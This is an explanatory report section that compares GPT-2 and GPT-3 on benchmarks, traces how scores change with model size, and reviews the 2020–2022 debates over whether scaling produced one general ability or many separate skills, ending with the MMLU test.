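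GPT-2 also answered only 4.1% of factual questions correctly on the Natural Questions test, although it got 63.1% right among the 1% of questions where it was most confident. The smallest of the four GPT-2 models got no more than 1% right. Translation was poor too, but Radford and colleagues were surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all. They found only 10 megabytes of French in the training text, which their filter had missed.

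### Tests that both models took

Brown and colleagues did not run GPT-2 on their new tests. The closest substitute is a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2 has. It has half as many layers as GPT-2, though each is wider. Like the full GPT-3, it takes longer inputs than GPT-2, has altered attention layers, and was trained on 300 billion tokens of the same text. Comparing it with GPT-2 gives a rough idea of what the changes in design and training achieved at about the same size, and comparing it with the full GPT-3 shows what the extra size added.

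| Test | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Small GPT-3 (1.3 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, perplexity (lower is better) | 35.8 | – | 20.5 |
| LAMBADA, % correct | 63.2 | 63.6 | 76.2 |
| Winograd, % correct | 70.7 | 76.9 | 88.3 |
| CoQA, F1 | 55 | 65.3 | 81.5 |
| Natural Questions, % correct | 4.1 | 9.7 | 29.9 |
| English to French, BLEU | 5 | 21.5 | 32.6 |
| French to English, BLEU | 11.5 | 31.1 | 39.2 |

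BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the last three rows, every model, including GPT-2, was given some solved examples first, although Radford and colleagues describe their tests as zero-shot. The scores in the other rows are zero-shot.

Penn Treebank, an old collection of news text, gives the cleanest comparison of text prediction. Most of it predates the web, and Brown and colleagues found that it was not in GPT-3's training text. They dropped several of GPT-2's other prediction tests because most of the material was. The fall in perplexity means that the probability the model gave to the correct next word, averaged over every word in the text (as a geometric mean), rose from 2.8% to 4.9%.

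LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The passages are chosen so that people can guess the word only if they have read the whole passage. GPT-2 often gave a word that could have continued the sentence but not ended it, so Radford and colleagues filtered out very common words, which raised its score from 52.7% to 63.2%. Brown and colleagues describe no such filter for GPT-3, so the near tie between GPT-2 and the small GPT-3 probably understates the gain from the new recipe.

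The Winograd test asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences where grammar alone doesn't settle it. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the reader has to work out whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Brown and colleagues found that 132 of the 273 test items were in GPT-3's training text, in a different format. They had tried to remove such overlaps before training, but a bug left many in place, and retraining the model would have cost too much. When they rescored GPT-3 on only the items with no detected overlap, its few-shot score fell from 88.6% to 86.2%, but it kept most of its lead over GPT-2.

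The new recipe helped some skills much more than others. In French-to-English translation, the small GPT-3 scores 19.6 points higher than GPT-2, which is 71% of the full GPT-3's 27.7-point gain. On Natural Questions, it achieves only 22% of the full model's gain. An obvious explanation is that GPT-3's training text contained far more French. If so, extra text of one kind mainly improved one skill, as it did for the imaginary model T. The evidence is only suggestive, because the recipe changed in many other ways and the two teams used different methods to choose the words of each translation.

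Even translation did not improve as a single skill. GPT-3 scored 39.5 from Romanian to English but 21.0 from English to Romanian. Brown and colleagues suspect that the tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, caused the gap, because OpenAI had built it for GPT-2 from almost entirely English text. A model that writes English very well also needs to know less Romanian to translate from Romanian than into it.

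### The same recipe at eight sizes

Brown and colleagues published the scores of all eight versions of GPT-3 on 51 tasks (counting each direction of translation and each round of a test separately). These are the few-shot scores on some of them, from the version closest to GPT-2 in size upwards:

| Task | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
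| Two-digit addition | 4.5 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Three-digit addition | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
| Removing symbols from a word | 4.2 | 6.6 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 32.1 | 42.3 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| SAT analogies | 40.6 | 48.4 | 51.9 | 53.5 | 65.2 |
| CoQA | 66.8 | 73.2 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 85.0 |
| SuperGLUE average | 60.0 | 64.3 | 63.6 | 66.9 | 73.2 |
| RACE (high school) | 41.4 | 42.3 | 44.7 | 45.1 | 46.8 |
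| ANLI round 1 | 32.5 | 33.5 | 33.1 | 33.3 | 36.8 |
| WiC | 53.0 | 51.6 | 53.1 | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| Reversed words | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions, which the model had to answer from memory. The analogies come from an American college entrance exam. For each one, the model had to choose which of five pairs of words has the same relationship as a given pair. Guessing would score 20%, and the average applicant scored 57%. SuperGLUE is a set of eight tests of language understanding, and RACE uses questions from school English exams.

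The largest version beat the 1.3-billion-parameter version on all 51 tasks in the few-shot setting, which is about as much support as a comparison of two models can give the ranking claim. Between neighbouring sizes, scores sometimes fall as the model gets larger. The ranking also depends on whether the prompt includes examples. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the largest version did worse than the 1.3-billion-parameter version without examples (60.5% against 62.4%) but much better with them (77.5% against 64.1%).

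Some differences between gains are unavoidable. The 1.3-billion-parameter version already scored 66.8 on CoQA, so the full GPT-3 couldn't gain 80 points there, as it did in three-digit addition. A small gain can also mean that a test is very hard. Unequal gains therefore do not rule out a single ability.

Arithmetic improved most abruptly. For each kind of sum, Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 problems and counted only exactly correct answers. Later researchers examined how far the abruptness depends on this scoring rule. To check whether the model had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's wrong answers also suggested that it was trying to calculate, since it often failed to carry a 1. Oddly, it was better at three-digit subtraction (94.2%) than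 at three-digit addition, and it got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right.

These scores also allow a test of the prediction claim. Suppose a researcher in 2020 had only the 1.3-billion and 13-billion versions, and assumed that each tenfold increase in size would add the same number of points. For the 175-billion version, the researcher would have predicted 74.7 for the SuperGLUE average and 68.1 for analogies, close to the real scores of 73.2 and 65.2. The prediction for TriviaQA would have been 86.2, which is 15 points too high, and the prediction for three-digit addition would have been 17.3, far below the real score of 80.4. Size predicted some scores well, but predicting when language models would be able to add would have required a separate curve for addition.

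### Tasks that stayed near chance

WiC ("words in context") gives two sentences that contain the same word and asks whether the word has the same meaning in both. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the official test questions, about the same as guessing, which scores 50%. It scored 55.3% on a separate set of questions, but that set had only 638 questions, and the score depended on which solved examples the model was shown. With another random choice of examples, it scored 51.4%. Brown and colleagues also tried several ways of phrasing the task, and none worked well.

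Without examples, all eight versions of GPT-3 scored 0% on WiC. Random guessing would get about half the questions right, so a score of zero can't measure how well the models understood words. It presumably reflects a mismatch between the models' outputs and the expected answers. This is an extreme example of how benchmark scores always depend partly on the test procedure.

In ANLI, a model reads a short passage and a statement, then decides whether the statement follows from the passage, contradicts it, or does neither. The question writers looked for questions that existing models got wrong. Guessing scores 33% on average. In the first of the test's three rounds, the versions of GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters all scored between 30.9% and 33.5%. The full GPT-3 scored 36.8%, which is only slightly better, given that guessing on 1,000 questions will often produce a score 1.5 points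 above or below the average. GPT-3 did best in the third round, with 40.2%.

Brown and colleagues noticed that both tests require comparing two pieces of text, and suggested that GPT-3 might be at a disadvantage because it processes text only from left to right. When it processes the first sentence of a WiC question, it can't use the second. BERT, a family of models that Google introduced in 2018, can use the text on both sides of every word. BERT-Large has 355 million parameters, making it about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, but it scored 69.6% on WiC after fine-tuning, so the task was not beyond the language models of the time.

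In the reversed-words test, the model is given a reversed word such as "stcejbo" and has to answer "objects". GPT-3 got 44 words in 10,000 right (0.44%). Some of the words were palindromes such as "kayak", which can be answered by copying the input. GPT-3 did much better when it had to recover a word with a random symbol or space between its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", getting 67.2% right.

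The tokeniser may explain much of this contrast. GPT-3's tokens are often whole words or large parts of them, so the model does not receive a word as a series of letters. But the tokeniser does not merge letters with punctuation marks, so when symbols are inserted into a word, the model receives its letters largely separately. The tokeniser usually splits a reversed word into a few unfamiliar pieces. The two puzzles measured very different things in GPT-3, although a human tester might well expect them to measure the same thing, since people would find both easy once they saw the trick.

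Later models did better on all three tasks. In 2022, Google reported that PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, scored well above chance on ANLI and somewhat above it on WiC. Like GPT-3, PaLM processes text from left to right, so working in one direction may make these tasks harder but doesn't make them impossible. More recent chatbots can usually reverse a common word, especially if they first write out its letters one at a time. Developers now compare their leading models on much harder tests and rarely report results on these three.

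### Could readers spot machine-written news?

Unlike most benchmark questions, a writing task has no correct answer, so Brown and colleagues measured writing indirectly, by testing whether people could tell a model's news articles from real ones. They took 25 headlines and subheadings from newser.com and had each version of GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words to go with each headline. For each version, around 80 people in the United States saw the headlines, each followed by either the real article or the model's. They rated each article on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle.

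The scores below exclude "I don't know" answers. The control was a small model that the researchers set up to write badly, to check that participants were paying attention.

| Author of the machine-written articles | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Control | 86% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% |
| 350 million | 61% |
| 760 million | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% |
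| 13 billion | 55% |
| 175 billion | 52% |

Readers could hardly tell the largest version's articles from real ones. Their accuracy was 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 54%, and guessing would give 50%. Another test, with articles of about 500 words, also gave 52%. Across the eight sizes, accuracy showed a clear but unsteady decline as the models got larger. Readers were less accurate with the 350-million-parameter version than with the one twice its size, and accuracy barely changed between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

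This test measures whether short articles look normal, which is only part of writing well. GPT-3 had no access to the facts behind the headlines, so it invented details, and most participants could not have known which were wrong. In longer texts, Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 repeated itself, became less coherent and sometimes contradicted itself. The test also can't show much further improvement once readers are only guessing, unless a model's articles seem more human than the real ones.

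Radford and colleagues had prompted GPT-2 with the opening of a news story. When Brown and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-3, it often treated the opening as a tweet and continued with replies. GPT-3 was the more capable model, but it was worse at inferring the intended format from an opening alone, apparently because news made up a smaller share of its training text than of GPT-2's. The problem disappeared when the researchers put three real articles in the prompt.

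### Learning from examples in the prompt

If one improvement did raise many scores at once, the most plausible candidate in the GPT-3 results is the ability to work out a task from a few examples. Brown and colleagues found that solved examples often helped large models more than small ones. On LAMBADA, the examples show that the answer should be a single word that ends the sentence. Adding them lowered the score of the 1.3-billion-parameter version from 63.6% to 57.0% but raised the full GPT-3's from 76.2% to 86.4%. On the analogies, examples lowered the smaller version's score by 3.5 points and raised the larger one's by 11.5. The ability to learn from examples would be useful in almost any test, much like the executive processes in Kovacs and Conway's theory of human intelligence.

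But the pattern has many exceptions. On TriviaQA, examples added 12.4 points to the smaller version's score and 6.9 to the larger one's. In French-to-English translation, they added 28 points for the smaller version and 18 for the larger. On the Winograd test, the full GPT-3 scored almost the same with and without examples. On two-digit addition, it scored 76.9% without examples, while the 1.3-billion-parameter version scored 4.5% with 50 examples. Better use of examples can therefore explain part of the improvement on some tasks, which makes it more like a group factor than a general one.

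Brown and colleagues say it is also unclear whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one it practised during training, and that the answer could differ between tasks. GPT-3 can hardly have learned French from a page of sample translations, but few web pages contain words with random symbols between the letters, so it may have learned to handle those from the examples. If the examples mostly help a model recognise the task, the skills it then uses could still be separate.

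### Why a series of sizes cannot settle the matter

Comparing two models can't show whether the gains came from one general ability or many separate skills. The eight versions of GPT-3 don't offer much more evidence, because they differ only in size, apart from settings that OpenAI adjusted to suit each size. Any skills that improve with size will therefore correlate across the eight versions, even if the skills are separate.

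The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model has ten skills with nothing in common, except that each gains 10 points whenever the model becomes ten times larger. Each score also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and so a variance of 4. Across the eight sizes of GPT-3, the logarithm of size (to base 10) has a variance of 0.86. Since each unit is worth 10 points, size contributes 10² × 0.86 = 86 to the variance of each score. The expected correlation between any two skills is therefore about

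86 / (86 + 4) = 0.96

The first principal component of the ten tests would then explain (1 + 9 × 0.96)/10, or about 96%, of the variance. Anyone analysing these scores would find a dominant general factor, even though the ten skills are separate by construction.

The real scores behave in much the same way. Across the eight versions of GPT-3, the correlation between few-shot scores on two tasks mainly reflects how similar the shapes of their curves are. TriviaQA correlates at 0.94 with CoQA, but this need not reflect a shared understanding of language, because TriviaQA also correlates at 0.95 with reversing words, a task that even the best version got wrong more than 99% of the time. Its correlation with two-digit addition, which GPT-3 had mastered, is only 0.81. Scores on TriviaQA and reversed words both rise fairly steadily with the logarithm of model size, whereas addition scores stay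 low and then rise sharply.

To remove the effect of size, as Spearman removed the effect of age, we would test whether a model that is unusually good at trivia for its size is also unusually good at addition. The GPT-3 series can't be used for this test because it has only one model of each size. After adjusting for size, little would remain except random error and the bends in each task's curve of score against size.

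Better text prediction could be the common cause of larger models' gains across tasks, but the smooth fall in prediction error doesn't establish this. Brown and colleagues found that the average error followed a power law, falling by about the same percentage with each tenfold increase in computation, with hardly any deviation up to the full GPT-3. Because this error is averaged over all the tokens in a text, it could fall just as smoothly if thousands of separate skills improved at different model sizes. GPT-3's success in three-digit addition left no visible mark on the curve, presumably because sums are a tiny part of what people write.

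The comparison with BERT-Large is more informative, because the two models differ in design and training as well as in size. After fine-tuning, BERT-Large beat GPT-3's few-shot scores on four of the eight SuperGLUE tests and lost on the other four. It led by 20 points on WiC, while GPT-3 led by 21 on COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event. So neither model is consistently better, even though all the tests concern language. However, BERT-Large was trained on thousands of examples from these tests and GPT-3 was given only 32 per test, so part of the split may come from this difference in preparation rather than from the models.

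## How the jump was interpreted, 2020 to 2022

GPT-3 beat GPT-2 on every test that OpenAI scored for both, but observers disagreed about what had improved. Some thought a single ability was growing with model size. Others thought GPT-3 had much the same skills as GPT-2 but made fewer mistakes, or that it still lacked something essential. They argued mostly on blogs and did few experiments, although some of their predictions were specific enough to check against later models.

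### Why predicting text might require every skill

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern made the most detailed case for one improving ability. He argued that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they need only train larger networks on more data to get more sophisticated behaviour. He reasoned that people's writing depends on what they know about logic, causes and one another, so to predict that writing as well as a person could, a network would have to learn all of that.

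Gwern measures a network's error in bits per character. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, so a network that guesses blindly among 256 possible characters has an error of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the network's sentences start to make sense. People have an error of about 0.7 bits, and Gwern thinks that removing the last few tenths of a bit to reach that level requires most of what we call intelligence.

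He illustrates this with a sentence about a woman called Janelle, who ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A network that can't connect the name with the pronoun must guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit of error. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only 0.014 bits per character, though any reader would notice the wrong word. Subtler mistakes, such as treating a dead character as alive ten sentences later, affect the average even less, so a tiny fall in error could reflect a large gain in understanding.

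This explains why a network would need many skills, but not why those skills would form one ability. To explain that, Gwern pictures a large network as a vast number of smaller models that compete to predict the training text. Models that memorise win at first, because memorising is easiest. But a table of all the sums of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, while a method for adding needs only a few rules, so with enough examples the method becomes the simpler way to predict. Gwern applies the same reasoning to learning itself. When a text collection contains enough slightly different tasks, a general procedure for working out a task from its context is simpler than learning each task separately. He believed that GPT-3 had acquired such a procedure and GPT-2 had not.

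The case for a single ability depends on that last step, because a method for adding doesn't help with French. But if one procedure for learning tasks had produced all of GPT-3's gains, solved examples should have helped larger models more than smaller ones on every task, and on some tasks they didn't.

Gwern had also long been unconvinced by the argument, though he found it logically sound. He thought the necessary training might take more text than exists, or that a network might go on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him, partly because he calculated that it had halved GPT-2's error per token, from 3.3 to 1.73. The calculation appears to mix units. GPT-2's figure is in bits, but the formula he used for GPT-3 gives its error in nats, which are based on natural logarithms, and 1.73 nats is 2.5 bits. In matching units the error fell by about a quarter, though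 the two figures come from different texts. On Penn Treebank, the news text on which OpenAI scored both models, the error fell by 16%.

Larger training runs kept producing better models, as Gwern had forecast, but size was only part of the reason. In 2022, DeepMind reported that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on a wide range of tests after training on more than four times as much text. Developers also began training models in particular skills. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, averaged 74% on an American mathematics contest where the company's earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%. But people who compared answers from a preview version of o1 with GPT-4o's preferred the preview's answers in mathematics and programming, but not in personal writing. Extra training had improved some skills far more than others, as it did for the imaginary model T.

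### Fewer mistakes or new abilities?

Gwern also tried to measure the improvement in writing by counting how many poems he had to read to find one worth showing to others. He had to read 50 to 100 with the largest GPT-2 and, once he had found a good prompt, about five with GPT-3. He had fine-tuned GPT-2 on poetry but used GPT-3 without fine-tuning, which makes the gain more striking. But these figures are one reader's estimates, and he knew which model had written each poem.

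In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist quotes these figures and thinks they hide something important. He argues that scaling mostly makes existing skills more reliable. He wrote the essay in July 2021 and published it that November as an unfinished draft, with a warning that he no longer fully endorsed it.

Nostalgebraist thinks that language models' mistakes are mostly random or dependent on wording, whereas teachers usually assume that a student's mistakes reveal gaps in knowledge. A student who gets half the questions right in a mathematics test may know only half the methods, but could get the same score by knowing them all and slipping at random, or by being able to "solve for X" but not to "find X". Nostalgebraist had read tens of thousands of samples, many of them from a bot he ran on Tumblr, and had moved the bot to a larger model three times.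 Each time, he could barely notice the difference. The larger models wrote sensibly for longer, but their eventual mistakes were just as absurd. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, for example, Dumbledore dies and is later alive in a hospital wing.

Another pseudonymous writer, janus, replied that fewer mistakes can amount to a new ability. If a task takes n steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. janus gave the figures for 100 steps, and the same formula gives those for 10:

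| Chance of getting one step right | 10-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The first improvement in reliability greatly raises the success rate on the short task, while the second helps mainly on the long one. A single quantity can therefore produce large gains on different tests at different times, much as with the imaginary models A to D. nostalgebraist accepted that this might explain GPT-3's sudden success at arithmetic, but he pointed out that writing a passage also takes many steps, and the quality of the models' writing had improved smoothly. In the formula, one wrong step makes the whole task fail, but a slightly odd word rarely ruins a paragraph.

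nostalgebraist went on to predict that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. That prediction failed. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His diagnosis of what GPT-3 lacked has aged better. He described his own reasoning as a game between a "babbler", which produces arguments, and a "critic", which throws most of them away. GPT-3 could not take back a bad argument once it had written one. He expected that a language model would need to be part of a larger system to reason well, but reasoning models do much of the criticism in their own output, where they check a first attempt and try another.

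### Knowing what the question is

A model's score on a prompted task depends on whether it can do the task and whether it correctly identifies which task the prompt calls for. Larger models are better at both, so nostalgebraist argues that rising scores exaggerate the growth in skill. Any single score may also understate what a model can do, because GPT-3 was trained to predict what a writer would put next, including any mistakes.

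Some of janus's experiments support this. GPT-3 sorted lists of five numbers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in ordinary English, and 50% of the time when the prompt contained ten solved examples. When janus wrote the prompt in the style of Python documentation, with no examples, GPT-3 was correct 76% of the time. The style added no information about how to sort, so GPT-3 must have been able to sort better than the first two scores suggested.

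In translation, janus found that GPT-3 without examples often repeated the French sentence or started a new line instead of attempting the task. Examples seem to have helped mainly by showing that a translation was wanted. Even the score on WiC, the test of word meanings on which GPT-3 had done no better than guessing, depended partly on the prompt. A user named Matt Brockman soon raised it well above chance by rewriting the prompt.

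nostalgebraist also doubted a claim by OpenAI researchers that models with 100 million parameters name George Washington whichever president they are asked for, and that only those with about 3 billion know the order of the presidents. He gave GPT-2 a list of presidents with their dates in office and recorded its prediction for each next name. Even when a small model's first guess was wrong, the right name was often among its top ten. But the list gave far more help than a bare question, and GPT-2 may have met similar lists in training, so this shows only that the small models had some knowledge that the questions missed.

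To separate skill from guesswork, nostalgebraist recommended fine-tuning, which makes the task clear to the model. The far smaller BERT-Large, once fine-tuned, often matched GPT-3's few-shot scores, so he argued that either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts revealed or the extra size had added very little. He originally wrote that nobody knew which, but corrected this in November 2021 because researchers had by then found a way to tune the prompt itself that made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. He knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

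There was already good evidence that larger models do better even when the task is clear. In 2019, Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google fine-tuned five sizes of a model called T5 on SuperGLUE, the set of language tests that OpenAI later used for GPT-3. The average score rose from 63.3 for the smallest model, with 60 million parameters, to 88.9 for the largest, with 11 billion. So larger models' gains can't all come from being better at guessing what a prompt asks for.

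In 2022, OpenAI asked people to compare answers from GPT-3 with answers from InstructGPT, a version it had trained further on human-written answers and people's rankings of its outputs. They preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. In their judgment, the extra training improved the answers more than making the model over 100 times larger did.

### How one training goal spreads improvement

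nostalgebraist's argument about training may be the most useful part of his essay, because it explains how separate skills could improve together. The error behind perplexity, which researchers call the loss, is −ln p for each token, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct one. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 reduces the loss by 0.69, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 reduces it by only 0.011. A one-point improvement is thus worth about 63 times as much where the model is doing badly. Mathematicians call a curve of this shape convex. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss, so nostalgebraist expects a larger network to use its extra capacity first on the kinds of text it predicts worst. Every skill then improves, and none gets far ahead.

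The loss therefore has the same effect as the imaginary developer who bought equal amounts of all three kinds of text, and can produce a positive manifold without any underlying ability. Capacity is a shared cause here, but it is a resource rather than an ability.

The argument needs two qualifications. The average weights each kind of text by its share of the training data, so a model can remain very bad at something rare with almost no effect on the average. Some skills also need more capacity than others before they yield any improvement. Either could explain why three-digit addition lagged so far behind. nostalgebraist called arithmetic the only sudden jump he knew of, but later added that early results from the BIG-bench project included two more.

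### Marcus's failures and Alexander's rerun

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought that larger models would continue to lack something essential. In January 2020 he published a list of sentences that GPT-2 had completed badly. GPT-2 gave a total of five when the sentence described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another. It also completed a sentence about someone who grew up in Mykonos by saying that they spoke fluent Creole. Marcus concluded that training on text alone had produced "superficial and unreliable" knowledge and that it was time to consider other approaches. Later that year, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar list for GPT-3. In one example, someone drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the person died.

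In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the sentences from both lists to a more advanced version of GPT-3, as he reports in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. Of nine that GPT-2 had failed, the new version got five clearly right and two more arguably right. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, he gave it 4.5, with half a mark for a story about a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court. Alexander also tried similar questions to make sure that OpenAI hadn't added the right answers by hand.

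Some of the remaining mistakes came from unclear prompts. Given the prompt "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", the new model continued with "Spanish". Alexander defends this, since few Americans would bother to mention that they speak English. When he asked directly for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered "English".

These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because Marcus had chosen questions that the earlier models got wrong. A model that answers each question correctly half the time, at random, will fail about nine questions out of 18. If it is asked only those nine again, it will get four or five right without having improved. Alexander did not rerun GPT-2 for comparison. He also did not isolate the effect of size, since Marcus's reply suggests that the advanced version was InstructGPT.

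In his reply, which Alexander quotes in a second post on Astral Codex Ten, Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer had gone up between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But he saw no sign that the models had acquired what he called cognitive models of the world, and he offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected Marcus and Davis to succeed.

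Their main disagreement was over whether understanding the world takes a special component. Alexander suspected that the brain starts with simple pattern-matching and builds up to more abstract patterns, and that modelling the world is the most abstract kind. He considered this theory about as likely to be false as true. In its favour, he noted that when part of the brain dies, another part can often take over its job, which would be surprising if each part had its own design. He also asked a five-year-old the questions, and the child got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%. One child is a tiny sample, but the example shows that silly answers don't prove that a mind lacks such a component.

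OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and acknowledged in its technical report that the model sometimes made simple reasoning errors that seemed inconsistent with its competence in other areas. Marcus was right to expect such failures. However, chatbots now handle questions like those on his 2020 lists without a hand-built model of the world, which counts against his claim that they would need one. The chatbots may still have learned something that serves the same purpose, but correct answers alone can't show whether it is a separate part of the network.

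### Is general intelligence a quantity?

In June 2022, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated whether general intelligence is a coherent idea. Aaronson (2022) published both sides in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker calls the concept meaningless when applied to AI. He accepts the general factor in human test scores, but compares it to horsepower, a useful measurement that doesn't explain how a car moves. The factor sums up many things that make a brain efficient, such as the thickness of the cortex and the speed of nerve signals. He therefore accepts something like this report's prediction claim for people, but rejects the idea of a single mechanism.

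Pinker proposes to define intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball strategy may be clever if a team wants to win and stupid if it wants to lose, so he concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. That doesn't follow, because a few abilities could be useful for a great many goals. The ability to read a map, for example, helps with both robbing a bank and rescuing a climber.

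Aaronson admits that he can't define general intelligence, so he gives the example of a computer simulation of Albert Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster than Einstein did. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson thinks that almost everyone would call this simulation superintelligent, and that it must be possible in principle if the mind is a kind of computation.

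Pinker answers that speed is not the same as intelligence. Einstein was not a genius at politics, and thinking faster would only have led him to his impractical plan for a world government sooner. Speed also helps little in searching an enormous space of possible theories. If the number of theories doubles with each extra bit of complexity, a searcher who is a thousand times faster can reach theories only about ten bits more complex, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Faster scientists would also still have to wait for experiments.

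Aaronson replied that his example already includes Einstein's talent for finding the right theory without searching through all the others. That is a fair answer about superintelligence, but it doesn't establish a single scale, because the simulation would have the same strengths and weaknesses as Einstein. Speed is a real quantity that affects everything the simulation does, but it wouldn't help us decide whether Einstein was more intelligent than Jane Austen, whom Aaronson also imagines speeding up.

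Some of Pinker's remarks about language models were soon out of date. He observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could imitate them. A year later, a New York judge fined two lawyers for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Pinker also expected "better and better gadgets" and asked who would care whether the best automatic driver was also a good babysitter. But general-purpose chatbots now do much of the translation, summarising and programming that once required separate systems. Specialised programs still lead in chess and in predicting protein shapes, so a system that does many things well is not necessarily the best at each.

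### Many modules or one simple learner

An older debate, which began in 2008, was about how people would build a general AI. The economist Robin Hanson argued that such a system would be immensely complex and would grow out of many small projects that traded modules and ideas. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thought that one team might produce a fairly simple program, which would then learn many skills.

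In 2020, the developer Sharif Shameem showed that GPT-3 could write small web apps from a short description. Yudkowsky drew attention to one such demonstration, and some readers took it as a point against Hanson in the dispute. OpenAI had not built in any component for writing apps, so whatever GPT-3 had learned about them came from its training text. GPT-3 is mostly one kind of layer repeated many times, and that year the programmer Andrej Karpathy published a working version of the GPT design in about 300 lines of code.

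This is good evidence that a simple program can acquire many skills, but it doesn't show how those skills are organised. The same learning rule could produce one general method or thousands of specialised ones. Even Gwern, who expected simple networks to become generally intelligent, describes a large network as a collection of countless smaller models.

Hanson had also said that a complex system needs a lot of good content as well as a good structure. GPT-3 is consistent with that, since it learned from a huge amount of human writing. Developers have since commissioned large amounts of new material from programmers, mathematicians and other specialists, and connected their models to search engines and tools for running code. The network at the centre still has a fairly simple design, but the products built around it look a little more like the patchwork Hanson expected.

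## Broad tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, 2020 to 2023

People arguing over GPT-3 in 2020 relied on a few dozen tests, mostly of language, and on their own examples. Over the next three years, researchers built much broader sets of tests, covering school and university subjects, competition mathematics, and more than 200 tasks contributed by volunteers. A broad set can show whether a model improved evenly across tests, which an average score hides. Researchers also found tests on which larger models did worse.

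### Why researchers widened the tests

The best language models beat people on GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018, within a year, and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about the same time. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that these tests left out some part of understanding language, because the same models still understood it much less well than people do. Developers were also training models on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, yet hardly any test covered the specialised knowledge in those sources.

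The MMLU benchmark has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice papers for medical licensing exams. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues, who created the benchmark, estimate that experts in each subject would score about 90%.

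GPT-3 averaged 43.9%. A model that scored 43.9% in every subject would have the same average, but GPT-3 scored 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry. Guessing makes the gap look smaller than it is. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k)/4

By this formula, GPT-3 knew about 59% of the answers in foreign policy, 1% in chemistry and 25% overall.

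### GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 57 subjects

Hendrycks and colleagues grouped the subjects into four areas, one of which, "Other", includes medicine and business. UnifiedQA is a version of Google's T5 that other researchers had fine-tuned on several sets of questions.

| Model | Preparation | Humanities | Social sciences | Science and mathematics | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Fine-tuned | 32.8 | 33.3 | 30.2 | 33.1 | 32.4 |
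| GPT-3 (2.7 billion) | Few-shot | 24.4 | 30.9 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 25.9 |
| GPT-3 (6.7 billion) | Few-shot | 26.1 | 21.6 | 25.6 | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| GPT-3 (13 billion) | Few-shot | 27.1 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | Few-shot | 40.8 | 50.4 | 36.7 | 48.8 | 43.9 |
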